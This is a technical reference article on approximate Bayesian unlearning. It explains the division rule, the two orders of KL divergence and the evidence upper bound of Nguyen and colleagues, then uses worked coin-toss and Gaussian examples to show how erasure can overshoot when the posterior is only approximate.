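# Reverse KL and the Evidence Upper Bound in Approximate Bayesian Unlearning: Why Erasure Can Go Too Far, and What λ Does

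## What is approximate Bayesian unlearning, and which KL divergence is the "reverse" one?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model, ideally so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Approximate Bayesian unlearning aims to do this for Bayesian models, which have a probability distribution over their parameters instead of a single setting of them. The method divides the influence of the unwanted examples out of that distribution. It is approximate because, for most models, neither the starting distribution nor the result of the division can be computed exactly.

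Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, proposed two objectives for approximate Bayesian unlearning. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the gap between the distribution that the method returns and the one it aims at, but they put the two distributions in opposite orders. One objective can ruin a model in cases where the other leaves it working well. A threshold called λ switches erasure off in regions of parameter space where the starting distribution has very low density.

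### Why remove data, and why not simply retrain?

People may ask for their data to be removed from a model. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a "right to be forgotten", which *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) interprets as requiring providers of machine learning models to offer a way to delete data or its contribution to training. An operator may also discover after training that some of the data was malicious. For instance, it may have contained backdoored examples, which teach a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. The operator then wants the model as it would have been without the malicious data. Statisticians have an older use for the same operation in cross-validation, where they test a model on examples held out of its training. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone,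 2026) points out that this too requires the distribution that training without those examples would have produced.

Retraining from scratch on the remaining examples would settle all of these cases. But the examples to erase are usually few, so removing them this way can take nearly as much computation as building the original model. An operator could also store checkpoints throughout training and return to one saved before the unwanted examples were used. Rawat and colleagues consider both approaches often too resource-intensive to be practical.

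Nguyen and colleagues list a few kinds of model that have exact shortcuts: the naive Bayes classifier, linear regression, k-means clustering and item-item collaborative filtering, a technique used for product recommendations. Neural networks and most other models need approximate unlearning, where the choice of objective can cause what they call catastrophic unlearning, in which a model performs considerably worse after erasure than one retrained on the remaining data.

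This definition compares the unlearned model with the retrained model, not with its own earlier performance. Suppose a banknote classifier has its best examples of forgeries erased and gets worse at spotting them. If retraining without those examples would have reduced its accuracy just as much, the unlearning was not catastrophic. The definition doesn't quantify "considerably", so borderline cases are a matter of judgement. To avoid catastrophic unlearning, one earlier method capped the loss that the erased data could contribute, and another added a term to preserve information about the remaining data. Nguyen and colleagues wanted an objective that measured the distance to the retrained model directly and prevented the damage without such additions.

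### The division rule

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, p(θ), a distribution that describes how plausible each setting of the parameters θ is before any data are observed. The likelihood, p(D|θ), is the probability of the data D under a given setting. The posterior, p(θ|D), is the distribution over parameters after training, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to integrate to one.

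Call the examples to forget the erased data, D_e, and all the others the remaining data, D_r. Together they make up the full data D. The goal of unlearning is the retrained posterior, p(θ|D_r). Learning from D_r first and from D_e second leads to the same place as learning from everything at once, so Bayes' rule connects the two posteriors:

p(θ|D) = p(θ|D_r) · p(D_e|θ, D_r) / p(D_e|D_r)

If the two data sets are independent given the parameters, p(D_e|θ, D_r) reduces to the ordinary likelihood p(D_e|θ). The denominator p(D_e|D_r) does not depend on θ and only sets the scale. Solving for the retrained posterior gives the division rule:

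p(θ|D_r) ∝ p(θ|D) / p(D_e|θ)

For example, suppose a coin has probability θ of landing heads, with a uniform prior on θ, and ten tosses give seven heads and three tails. The posterior is then proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³. To remove two heads and a tail from the data, we divide the posterior by their likelihood, θ²(1−θ). The result is proportional to θ⁵(1−θ)², which is exactly the posterior from the other seven tosses, and we don't need to revisit those tosses to compute it.

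The independence condition holds whenever each example is a separate draw given the parameters. It can fail for a time series in which each value depends on the one before. Montcho and colleagues show that the rule still holds in that case if the divisor is p(D_e|θ, D_r), but evaluating this factor generally requires the remaining data, which removes much of the rule's appeal. They also derive the rule from an information-accounting criterion that the econometrician Arnold Zellner devised for Bayes' theorem. Under this criterion, the retrained posterior is the only distribution that removes the contribution of the erased data without losing other information.

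An operator with the exact posterior could also serve erasure requests one at a time, in any order, and get the same result, because dividing by one factor and then by another is the same as dividing by their product.

### KL divergence and its two orders

The coin is easy because its prior and likelihood have matching forms. In most models the posterior has no closed form, since the rescaling requires an integral over all the parameters at once. One then works with a simpler distribution in its place and needs a measure of how far off it is. The KL divergence between two distributions a and b is

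KL[a ‖ b] = ∫ a(θ) log( a(θ) / b(θ) ) dθ

The KL divergence between two distributions is the log ratio of the first density to the second, averaged over draws from the first. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, because swapping the arguments changes which distribution supplies the draws. A region where that distribution has almost no mass contributes little to the average, even if the other has plenty there.

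A standard example fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) to a target with two peaks. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works it out in general form; the numbers below are this reference's own arithmetic. Let the target be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and call the single Gaussian the candidate. Minimising KL[target ‖ candidate] has an exact solution, in which the candidate has the mean and variance of the whole target, here 0 and 1 + 6²/4 = 10. This gives one broad hump over both peaks. Minimising KL[candidate ‖ target] has no closed-form solution, but the numerical solution covers one peak, with a mean near 3 or −3 and a variance near 1, and misses the other.

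| Candidate | KL[candidate ‖ target] | KL[target ‖ candidate] |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mean 3, variance 1 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Broad: mean 0, variance 10 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The row with the lower divergence depends on the order. The value 0.69 is the logarithm of 2, because nearly all draws from the narrow candidate fall near 3, where its density is twice the target's. The missing peak at −3 has almost no effect on this average. In the opposite order, the draws come from the target, and half of them fall near −3. There, the logarithm of the target's density divided by the candidate's averages about 17.3, and these draws account for all of the large value.

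The broad candidate is also flawed, because its density is highest at 0, between the peaks, where it is about 28 times the target's. If θ were the parameter of a real model, many draws from this candidate would be values that the data hardly support. So neither order is right in general, and the choice depends on which error does more harm and how restricted the candidate is. If the candidate is flexible enough to match the target exactly, both divergences can reach zero and the two orders agree. Otherwise, according to *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024), minimising KL[candidate ‖ target] tends to give distributions that are too narrow, and minimising KL[target ‖ candidate] tends to give distributions that are too wide.

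### Variational inference and what it leaves at hand

Variational inference replaces the posterior by the closest member of a manageable family of distributions. As *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012) sets out, "closest" means the smallest KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ|D)]. Nobody can compute this number directly, because it contains the unknown scale of the posterior. What one can compute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

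ELBO = E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)]

Here E_q is the average over draws from q. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises departure from the prior. The ELBO equals log p(D), the log of the "evidence", minus the divergence we want to minimise. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Variational inference uses KL[q ‖ posterior] because samples from the posterior are rarely available in ordinary training. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), this order suits problems where one can evaluate the prior and the likelihood but cannot easily sample from the posterior. The opposite order, KL[posterior ‖ q], is more convenient when such samples are available.

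The most common family is the mean-field approximation, which treats all parameters as independent. With Gaussian factors, a neural network needs two numbers per weight, a mean and a variance, instead of the usual one. The mean-field approximation cannot represent correlations, and ignoring them makes it overconfident when it is fitted by minimizing KL[q ‖ posterior], as in variational inference. For example, take a Gaussian posterior over two parameters, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. By this reference's own calculation, the best independent Gaussian under KL[q ‖ posterior] gives each parameter a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Under KL[posterior ‖ q], both variances are 1. This agrees with a general result in Teh's *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning* that minimizing KL[posterior ‖ q] with approximations of this kind gives the correct distribution for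 each parameter on its own.

Whoever receives an erasure request therefore does not usually hold p(θ|D). They hold an approximate posterior, q(θ|D), which variational inference fitted to the full data, together with the erased data. Nguyen and colleagues assume nothing more than this. Their methods use no remaining data and no information about how far q(θ|D) lies from the exact posterior. Rawat and colleagues adopt the same restriction. The natural move is to apply the division rule anyway, with the approximation in place of the exact posterior:

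p̃(θ|D_r) ∝ q(θ|D) / p(D_e|θ)

This is the estimated target, which stands in for the unknown retrained posterior. In the coin example, division gave the exact answer because the likelihood of the three tosses was a factor of the posterior. Here the erased data affected q(θ|D) only through a fit, so p(D_e|θ) need not be a factor of the fitted distribution. Rawat and colleagues stress that the estimated target is not guaranteed to lie close to the retrained posterior. They add that repeated use can propagate errors, so serving requests one by one now has a drawback.

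The estimated target also tends to have an awkward shape, even when q(θ|D) is Gaussian, so the method needs a second fit after the division. It starts from a candidate distribution, which Nguyen and colleagues set to q(θ|D), adjusts it until it is close to the estimated target, and returns it as the unlearned distribution. Closeness again means a small KL divergence, but this time we can choose between the two orders.

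### Which order is "reverse"?

The literature gives the two orders conflicting names. Most textbooks and tutorials call KL[target ‖ candidate] the forward KL and KL[candidate ‖ target] the reverse KL. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) and *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* follow this usage, as does recent research on image generation such as *TMPO* (2026). Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, names the divergences by their behaviour instead, as "exclusive" and "inclusive". The course notes *Variational inference* call KL[candidate ‖ target] exclusive, since minimising it can miss a peak of the target, and KL[target ‖ candidate] inclusive.

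Nguyen and colleagues call KL[target ‖ candidate] the "reverse KL", which is the opposite of textbook usage. They treat KL[candidate ‖ target] as the normal order because variational inference minimises it. Teh also calls KL[target ‖ candidate] "the reversed KL", after presenting the usual variational order. Montcho and colleagues call minimising KL[candidate ‖ retrained posterior] a "forward-KL projection", which fits Nguyen and colleagues' usage and contradicts the textbooks.

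| Usage | KL[candidate ‖ target] | KL[target ‖ candidate] |
|---|---|---|
| Most textbooks | reverse, exclusive | forward, inclusive |
| Nguyen and colleagues | EUBO (the objective) | reverse KL |
| Montcho and colleagues | forward | no name given |
| This reference | EUBO | rKL |

A reader who meets "reverse KL" in the work of Nguyen and colleagues and looks it up will probably find a warning about approximations that are too narrow and settle on a single peak. That warning applies to their other objective, which they minimise through an evidence upper bound (EUBO). This reference therefore uses EUBO for the objective built on KL[candidate ‖ target] and rKL for the one built on KL[target ‖ candidate], and it gives the order of the arguments wherever it could be unclear.

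## How does the evidence upper bound turn forgetting into an optimisation problem?

Suppose for now that the operator holds the exact posterior p(θ|D) and wants the distribution u(θ), from some manageable family, that is closest to the retrained posterior p(θ|D_r). This means minimising KL[u ‖ p(θ|D_r)], just as variational inference on the remaining data would. The operator can't evaluate this divergence directly because it contains the retrained posterior, so Nguyen and colleagues use the division rule to rewrite it in terms of things the operator already has.

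### From the division rule to the bound

The definition of the divergence gives

KL[u ‖ p(θ|D_r)] = E_u[log u(θ) − log p(θ|D_r)]

where E_u is the average over draws from the candidate. In logarithms, and with its scale p(D_e|D_r) included, the division rule is

log p(θ|D_r) = log p(θ|D) + log p(D_e|D_r) − log p(D_e|θ)

Substitute this into the definition. The term log p(D_e|D_r) does not depend on θ, so it comes out of the average:

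KL[u ‖ p(θ|D_r)] = E_u[log p(D_e|θ)] + KL[u ‖ p(θ|D)] − log p(D_e|D_r)

The part that depends on the candidate is the evidence upper bound:

EUBO(u) = E_u[log p(D_e|θ)] + KL[u ‖ p(θ|D)]

Rearranging gives Proposition 2 of Nguyen and colleagues:

EUBO(u) = log p(D_e|D_r) + KL[u ‖ p(θ|D_r)]

Here p(D_e|D_r) is the probability that a model trained on the remaining data would assign to the erased data. This probability is the same for every candidate, so lowering the EUBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Because a divergence is never negative, the EUBO cannot go below log p(D_e|D_r), which makes it an upper bound on a log evidence, whereas the ELBO is a lower bound on one.

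The two bounds are closely linked. The ELBO for the remaining data equals log p(D_r) − KL[u ‖ p(θ|D_r)]. If we add it to the EUBO (a step that is this reference's own), the divergences cancel:

EUBO(u) + ELBO for D_r = log p(D_e|D_r) + log p(D_r) = log p(D)

The sum of the EUBO and the ELBO for the remaining data is the same for every candidate, so lowering the EUBO raises that ELBO by the same amount. Unlearning and variational retraining therefore have the same best candidate within a given family. Retraining requires going through the remaining data, while minimising the EUBO requires only the erased data and the full-data posterior. If one example in a hundred must be erased, each pass over the data is about a hundred times shorter for unlearning than for retraining.

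Unlearning with the EUBO matches variational retraining, including its errors. A candidate made of independent Gaussians will be overconfident after unlearning, just as it would be after retraining. The operator can use differences in the EUBO to compare candidates, but cannot use its value to confirm that unlearning has succeeded, because log p(D_e|D_r) is unknown and the optimiser may have stopped well above it.

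### Forgetting and retention

The likelihood term, E_u[log p(D_e|θ)], is the forgetting term, and minimising it moves the candidate towards parameters that make the erased data improbable. The retention term, KL[u ‖ p(θ|D)], grows as the candidate moves away from the full-data posterior, which also reflects everything the model learned from the remaining data. Nguyen and colleagues regard the retention term as the protection against catastrophic unlearning that earlier methods had to add by hand. In the evidence upper bound, both the term and its weight of one follow from the division rule.

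The coin from the previous section gives a numerical example of this balance. The full data were seven heads and three tails, of which two heads and one tail were erased. The table compares three candidates, using figures we calculated for this reference. For the last one, we divide the full-data posterior by the likelihood of the erased tosses twice, which leaves a density proportional to θ³(1−θ).

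| Candidate | Forgetting term | Retention term | EUBO | KL[candidate ‖ retrained posterior] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data posterior (nothing erased) | −2.0406 | 0 | −2.0406 | 0.0208 |
| Retrained posterior | −2.0869 | 0.0255 | −2.0614 | 0 |
| Erased tosses removed twice | −2.1833 | 0.1770 | −2.0063 | 0.0551 |

The lowest possible EUBO is log p(D_e|D_r) = log(7/55) = −2.0614, and the retrained posterior attains it. Removing the tosses twice makes them even less probable, but the retention term rises by more than the forgetting term falls. The resulting candidate is further from the retrained posterior than if nothing had been erased. The best candidate therefore gives the erased tosses the probability that a model which never saw them would give, rather than the lowest probability it can.

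### From parameters to predictions

Users of a model see its predictions, and Nguyen and colleagues first thought of comparing those. A Bayesian model predicts an outcome y by averaging p(y|θ) over its parameter distribution. This average often has no closed form, which makes it awkward to optimise. They therefore compare parameter distributions and justify the choice with their Proposition 1:

KL[u(y) ‖ p(y|D_r)] ≤ KL[u(θ) ‖ p(θ|D_r)]

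On the left are the predictions of the candidate and of the retrained posterior, and on the right the distributions themselves.

The proof rests on the convexity of the function t log t. Fix an outcome y and consider the ratio u(θ)/p(θ|D_r) at each θ. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Averaging the ratio with weights proportional to p(θ|D_r)·p(y|θ) gives

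u(y) log( u(y) / p(y|D_r) ) ≤ ∫ u(θ) p(y|θ) log( u(θ) / p(θ|D_r) ) dθ

Summing both sides over all possible outcomes turns the left side into the divergence between predictions. On the right, the probabilities p(y|θ) sum to one for each θ and drop out, leaving the divergence between parameter distributions. The same argument works with both divergences reversed.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, had proved a similar inequality for an attacker who inspects the weights of a neural network. The attacker may compute any function of the weights. The KL divergence between that function's distributions for the cleaned network and for one that never saw the erased data is at most the KL divergence between the two networks' weight distributions.

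The coin example shows that the converse of Proposition 1 is false. All three candidates in the table have a mean of 2/3, so they make identical predictions for the next toss even though their parameter distributions differ. Their predictions differ only for longer sequences, such as two heads in a row, which has probability 0.462 under the full-data posterior and 0.467 under the retrained one. An operator who checks only single predictions could conclude that a model has forgotten data when it has not changed. A large divergence between parameter distributions may also be harmless, because many settings of a neural network's weights can give the same predictions.

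### Does the EUBO also bound the test loss?

In *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, Jose and Simeone (2021) give another justification for the EUBO by deriving it from a bound on how well the unlearned model does on new data.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC bound limits how far the loss on new examples can exceed the loss on the training examples, and it holds with high probability over the random draw of the training data. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, shows that for a choice among M predictors the allowed excess grows with log M. A PAC-Bayesian bound covers a distribution ρ over predictors, and the KL divergence from ρ to a reference distribution π, the "prior", takes the place of log M. One version, due to Olivier Catoni, applies to n independent examples with losses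 between 0 and C. For any β > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[test loss] ≤ E_ρ[training loss] + βC²/(8n) + ( KL[ρ ‖ π] + log(1/δ) ) / β

The right side consists of a loss, a KL penalty and terms that do not depend on ρ. The EUBO also consists of a loss-like term and a KL penalty. In the usual theory, however, the prior must not depend on the training data, and the EUBO penalises distance from a distribution fitted to exactly those data. Jose and Simeone get round this with a theorem from Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, which allows priors that depend on the data. They take the distribution learned from the full data as the prior. If the m erased examples are a random subset of the training data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

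average test log-loss after unlearning ≤ EUBO/m + (1/m) log(ξ/δ)

The log-loss of an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it.

The constant ξ is the weak point of this bound. A high loss on the data raises the right side of Catoni's bound, but here a high loss on the erased data lowers it, even though those data come from the same population as the test examples, and ξ has to compensate. It averages the exponential of a sum, m times the test loss plus the total loss on the erased data, where the standard bounds have a difference of losses. By Jensen's inequality (this reference's own calculation), (1/m) log ξ is at least the learned model's average test loss plus its average loss on the erased examples. If both averages are 0.3 and the operator erases nothing, EUBO/m is −0.3 and the constant adds at least 0.6, so the bound on a test loss of 0.3 is at least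 0.3.

Jose and Simeone use the inequality only to motivate the objective, so they do not try to bound ξ. Rivasplata and colleagues stress that each new choice of prior requires a bound on ξ. The result explains why the EUBO looks like a learning objective, but it gives no numerical guarantee that an unlearned model will predict well.

Jose and Simeone apply the same theorem to the forgetting Lagrangian, the objective that Golatkar and colleagues proposed for deep networks:

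E[loss on D_r] + ν · KL[weights after cleaning ‖ weights of a reference model that never saw D_e]

The weight ν (λ in the original) is a multiplier and is unrelated to the threshold λ of Nguyen and colleagues. Unlike in the EUBO, the KL term here does the forgetting, because it pulls the weights towards those of a model trained without the erased data. The loss on the remaining data preserves what the model learned from that data. Golatkar and colleagues need this loss because the KL term alone can be minimised by adding enough random noise to the weights of both models, which makes them indistinguishable but useless.

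For this objective, the constant in Jose and Simeone's bound contains the usual difference between test loss and training loss, so it is more likely to be small. But the forgetting Lagrangian is harder to compute, because it uses the loss on the remaining data and its KL term involves the outcome of training without the erased data. Golatkar and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the KL term by comparing pairs of training runs that share a random seed. When the loss is quadratic, they also obtain a formula that moves the weights exactly to where retraining would have put them.

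### Why a KL penalty, and why with a weight of one?

So far the KL divergence has been a choice. Montcho and colleagues ask whether deletion could reasonably use anything else. Adapting a method from Zellner, they subtract the information that goes into a deletion from the information that comes out. They prove that the difference equals KL[candidate ‖ retrained posterior], so the retrained posterior is its only minimiser. If the candidate must belong to a restricted family, their criterion becomes the EUBO.

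This only partly answers the question, because Zellner's accounting measures information in logarithms from the outset, which naturally leads to a KL divergence. Another of their theorems assumes less. It covers generalised Bayesian inference, where a loss ℓ(θ) replaces the likelihood and the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−wℓ(θ)). The learning rate w sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker had shown in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) that the penalty for moving away from the prior must be a KL divergence if learning from two data sets in turn is to give the same result as learning from both at once.

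Montcho and colleagues prove the counterpart for deletion. They start from a current distribution P and choose the new distribution Q that minimises

−E_Q[ℓ(θ)] + D(Q, P)

where ℓ is the loss to be removed and D is any divergence that averages a smooth convex function g of the ratio Q/P over P. Then they require coherence: removing one loss and then another must have the same effect as removing their sum. The only penalty that passes is a positive multiple of KL[Q ‖ P].

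The proof restricts the parameter to two values. The minimum condition relates the difference in loss between these values to the derivative of g, evaluated at the ratio of new to old probability. When one deletion follows another, coherence requires the loss differences to add, while the ratios multiply. So the derivative of g, apart from a constant, must turn products into sums. The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, and integrating one gives the KL divergence.

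The theorem covers a class of penalties that includes KL[P ‖ Q], so it rules out the opposite order for the retention term. It does not rule out rKL as an objective. That objective measures the distance to the same target differently, and it has the same minimiser as the EUBO when the candidate is unrestricted.

If the multiple is v, called the deletion rate, the new distribution is proportional to P(θ) · exp(vℓ(θ)), and the rule is coherent for every value of v. Montcho and colleagues choose v by requiring that deleting all the data return the prior, which forces v = w. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, so v is also 1. This gives the division rule, and the retention term in the EUBO has a weight of one. A deletion rate of 2 would remove the coin tosses twice, as in the last row of the table. Some researchers use other weights for practical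 reasons, but they are then no longer aiming at the retrained posterior.

### Exact unlearning for Gibbs algorithms

Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, work out the same condition for a class of training procedures. A Gibbs algorithm draws its model at random from a distribution proportional to

Q(θ) · exp(−L₀(θ)/τ₀)

where Q is a reference distribution, L₀ is the average loss over all n₀ training examples and τ₀ > 0 is a regularisation factor (they write λ for it). The larger τ₀ is, the closer the algorithm stays to Q. Catoni's bound has a minimiser of this form. Gibbs algorithms also have a link to ordinary training, because Bermudez and colleagues cite work that identifies such distributions as the long-run behaviour of stochastic gradient descent.

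To erase n₁ of the examples and keep the other n₂, they look for the distribution with the highest average loss on the erased examples, minus a penalty of τ₁ times the KL divergence from the starting distribution. This is the EUBO with its sign changed, written for a general loss. They prove that the solution coincides with a Gibbs algorithm trained on the remaining examples alone if

τ₁ = (n₀/n₁) · τ₀ and τ₂ = (n₀/n₂) · τ₀

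where τ₂ is the regularisation factor of the retrained algorithm. The calculation uses only the erased examples and the starting distribution.

The average loss L₀ is a weighted sum, (n₁/n₀)L₁ + (n₂/n₀)L₂, of the average losses on the erased and the remaining examples. The starting distribution therefore contains the factor exp(−n₁L₁/(n₀τ₀)). Unlearning multiplies this distribution by exp(L₁/τ₁), which cancels that factor exactly when τ₁ = n₀τ₀/n₁. If τ₁ is larger, part of the erased data's influence remains. If it is smaller, the erased data get a negative weight, so models that fit them badly become more probable.

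Whether unlearning is exact depends on the value of τ₂. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are to be deleted and τ₀ = 0.01. Then τ₁ is 0.1, and the result matches retraining with τ₂ ≈ 0.0111, not with the original 0.01. An average over 900 examples gives each of them more weight than an average over 1,000, and the larger τ₂ compensates. In terms of each example's total loss, this is again the condition that the deletion rate equal the learning rate.

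### What all of this assumes

The cancellation requires the starting distribution to contain the likelihood, or the loss, of the erased data as a factor, as an exact posterior does. Where the likelihood of the erased data is close to zero, so is the posterior, unless the prior and the remaining data compensate. Dividing the posterior by this likelihood then gives a curve with a finite area of 1/p(D_e|D_r), and rescaling the curve gives the retrained posterior. Rawat and colleagues note that exact inference guarantees that the result is a valid distribution. Montcho and colleagues explicitly assume a finite area, and Bermudez and colleagues restrict the regularisation factors to values for which the corresponding integral is finite.

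An exact posterior is rarely available in a useful form. Without a closed form, we can still evaluate it up to scale as the prior times the likelihood of all the data, but this requires reading the remaining data at every step, which is the computation unlearning was meant to avoid. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues replace it in the retention term with the approximate posterior q(θ|D). The same algebra applies, with the estimated target replacing the retrained posterior, but the area under that target is no longer guaranteed to be finite. For example, if q(θ|D) is uniform and we divide it by the likelihood of the three erased tosses, θ²(1−θ), the area under the result is infinite and the EUBO has no lower limit.

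## Why can the evidence upper bound erase too much?

The EUBO leads to the retrained posterior only if the starting distribution contains the likelihood of the erased data as a factor, and an approximate posterior q(θ|D) generally does not. Since p(θ|D) is proportional to p(θ|D_r) · p(D_e|θ), we can rewrite the estimated target (the rearrangement is this reference's own) as

p̃(θ|D_r) ∝ p(θ|D_r) · q(θ|D) / p(θ|D)

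The estimated target is the retrained posterior multiplied by the ratio of the approximate posterior to the exact one. If this ratio is much higher in one region than elsewhere, the target has too much mass in that region, and minimising the EUBO moves the candidate towards it. The retention term can't correct this because it measures the distance to q(θ|D), which contains the error.

### Where the approximate posterior is least accurate

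In Remark 1, Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why q(θ|D) may be inaccurate, both of which apply mainly where its density is low. One is that variational inference minimises the reverse KL divergence, which hardly penalises q for missing mass that the exact posterior has, so q often underestimates the variance.

The other reason is that the optimiser estimates the ELBO from random draws from q and rarely gets one from a low-density region. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, about one draw in 1.7 million lies more than five standard deviations from the mean, so an optimiser that takes 100 draws per step gets one about every 17,000 steps. That far from the mean, the density of q depends on the shape of the chosen family and hardly at all on the data. Nguyen and colleagues add that q can be wrong where its density is high, but that a more flexible family reduces this error.

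Unlearning divides the approximate posterior by the likelihood of the erased data, so small errors in the tails can become large where that likelihood is small. Suppose the approximate posterior has density 10⁻⁶ at some θ and the exact one has density 10⁻⁸. This difference would not show up in predictions. But if the likelihood of the erased data at that θ is 10⁻⁷, dividing by it gives 10 and 0.1, and the negligible error may become the highest peak of the target. A good fit in training does not rule this out. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) shows that the variance of an approximation can be arbitrarily wrong even when its KL divergence from the posterior is small.

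Over-erasure depends on the direction of the errors as well as their location, which Remark 1 explains. If q underestimates the variance, its tails are too thin, so the ratio q(θ|D)/p(θ|D) is low there and too little is erased. Erasure goes too far when q is too wide. A one-dimensional Gaussian example, worked out for this reference, shows this exactly. It uses precisions (inverse variances) because the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add.

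Let the prior and the remaining data together give mean 0 and precision r, and let the erased data have precision ℓ. The exact full-data posterior then has precision r + ℓ and some mean μ. Suppose that q has the correct mean μ but precision a. Dividing by the likelihood of the erased data gives an estimated target with

precision a − ℓ and mean μ · (a − r − ℓ) / (a − ℓ)

| Precision of q | Estimated target | Result |
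|---|---|---|
| a > r + ℓ (too narrow) | mean between 0 and μ | too little erasure |
| a = r + ℓ (exact) | mean 0 | correct |
| ℓ < a < r + ℓ (too wide) | mean on the far side of 0 | too much erasure |
| a ≤ ℓ (far too wide) | improper | no answer |

As a falls towards ℓ, the denominator approaches zero and the overshoot grows without limit.

### Improper targets and wrong targets

Rawat and colleagues describe two ways that dividing by a likelihood can go wrong when that likelihood was not a factor of the starting distribution. The result may be improper, meaning that it has infinite area and is not a probability distribution, and then the procedure fails completely. Or the result may be proper but differ from the retrained posterior. They write that with Gaussian approximations, the outcome depends largely on the tails of the approximate posterior and of the likelihood.

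Rawat and colleagues first illustrate the problem with a Bayesian linear regression that has an exact posterior. Each observation adds a matrix to the precision matrix of the parameters, and unlearning subtracts it. They trained the model on five observations, and subtracting all five gave back the prior. Subtracting a point that the model had never been trained on produced what they call a "garbage posterior". Subtracting other untrained points, further away, can leave a matrix with negative precision in some direction, which no Gaussian can have. Although nobody would deliberately erase unused data, an approximate posterior may include only part of an observation's precision, and subtracting all of it then has a similar effect.

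The second illustration from Rawat and colleagues has one parameter. The prior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), which has two humps, and two observations contribute the likelihood factors exp(−(θ+1)²) and exp(−(θ−1)²). Multiplying the three gives an exact posterior proportional to exp(−θ⁴ − θ²/2). They replace this posterior with its Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak with the same curvature there. The θ⁴ term has no curvature at the peak, θ = 0, so the approximation omits it and is proportional to exp(−θ²/2).

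Now erase the observation at −1. Dividing the Laplace approximation by its likelihood gives

exp(−θ²/2) / exp(−(θ+1)²) = exp(θ²/2 + 2θ + 1)

which grows without limit in both directions. In the terms of the table above, the approximation has precision 1 and the erased factor has precision 2. The exact quotient is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + θ²/2 + 2θ), which is proper and peaks near 0.9, close to the observation that remains. The quartic term keeps its tails thin, and this is the term that the Laplace approximation lost.

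Rawat and colleagues consider the Laplace approximation especially prone to this failure because it is local. It finds the mean by optimisation, then takes the covariance from the curvature at a single point, and the difference between two such curvatures need not be positive. Variational inference fits the mean and variance together by averaging over a region, but it can still fail in this way, as the next example shows.

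### Two parameters and one erased observation

We constructed this example and its numbers for this report. A model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Under the retrained posterior, which combines the prior and the remaining data, they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and precision 1. The erased data consist of one observation of the sum θ₁ + θ₂, with precision k. To make different values of k comparable, we set the observed value to 2 + 1/k, so that for every k both parameters have a posterior mean of 1 given the full data.

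The exact full-data posterior has the precision matrix [[1+k, k], [k, 1+k]]. The off-diagonal entries arise because the observation constrains only the sum, so a higher θ₁ makes a lower θ₂ more plausible. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this dependence. Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that, for a Gaussian posterior, the mean-field Gaussian that minimises KL[q ‖ posterior] has the correct means and takes its precisions from the diagonal of the posterior's precision matrix. So q(θ|D) has mean 1 and precision 1 + k for each parameter here.

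Dividing by the likelihood subtracts the precision matrix of the observation, in which all four entries are k:

[[1+k, 0], [0, 1+k]] − [[k, k], [k, k]] = [[1, −k], [−k, 1]]

The estimated target now has a correlation between the parameters that no data support. The best mean-field candidate under the EUBO has the correct precision of 1 for each parameter, but its mean is −k/(1−k), whereas retraining gives 0.

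| k | EUBO mean (retraining gives 0) | KL from retrained posterior, before erasure | KL from retrained posterior, after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −9 | 1.17 | 81 |
| 1 or more | no minimum | – | – |

At k = 0.2, erasure overshoots slightly but still brings the model much closer to the retrained one. At k = 0.5, the means end up as far below 0 as they were above it, so erasure achieves almost nothing. At k = 0.9, the model's prediction for θ₁ + θ₂ goes from 2 before erasure to −18 after it, while retraining would give 0. For k ≥ 1, the target is improper, and the EUBO keeps falling however far the means decrease.

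At k = 0.9, moving both means from 1 to −9 lowers the EUBO's forgetting term by 200. The retention term would rise by 280 with the exact posterior, which would prevent the move, but it rises by only 190 with the mean-field posterior, so the EUBO falls. Because the mean-field posterior q is too wide in the direction of this move, a weight of one on the retention term, which is right for an exact posterior, makes the penalty too small.

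When an optimiser starts from q, both means begin at 1, decrease, and pass the correct value, 0, before they reach the incorrect value, −k/(1−k). The EUBO keeps falling after the means pass 0, by a further 0.5 at k = 0.5 and by 8.1 at k = 0.9, so its value does not show that the candidate has gone too far. For k of 1 or more, the result depends entirely on when the optimiser stops.

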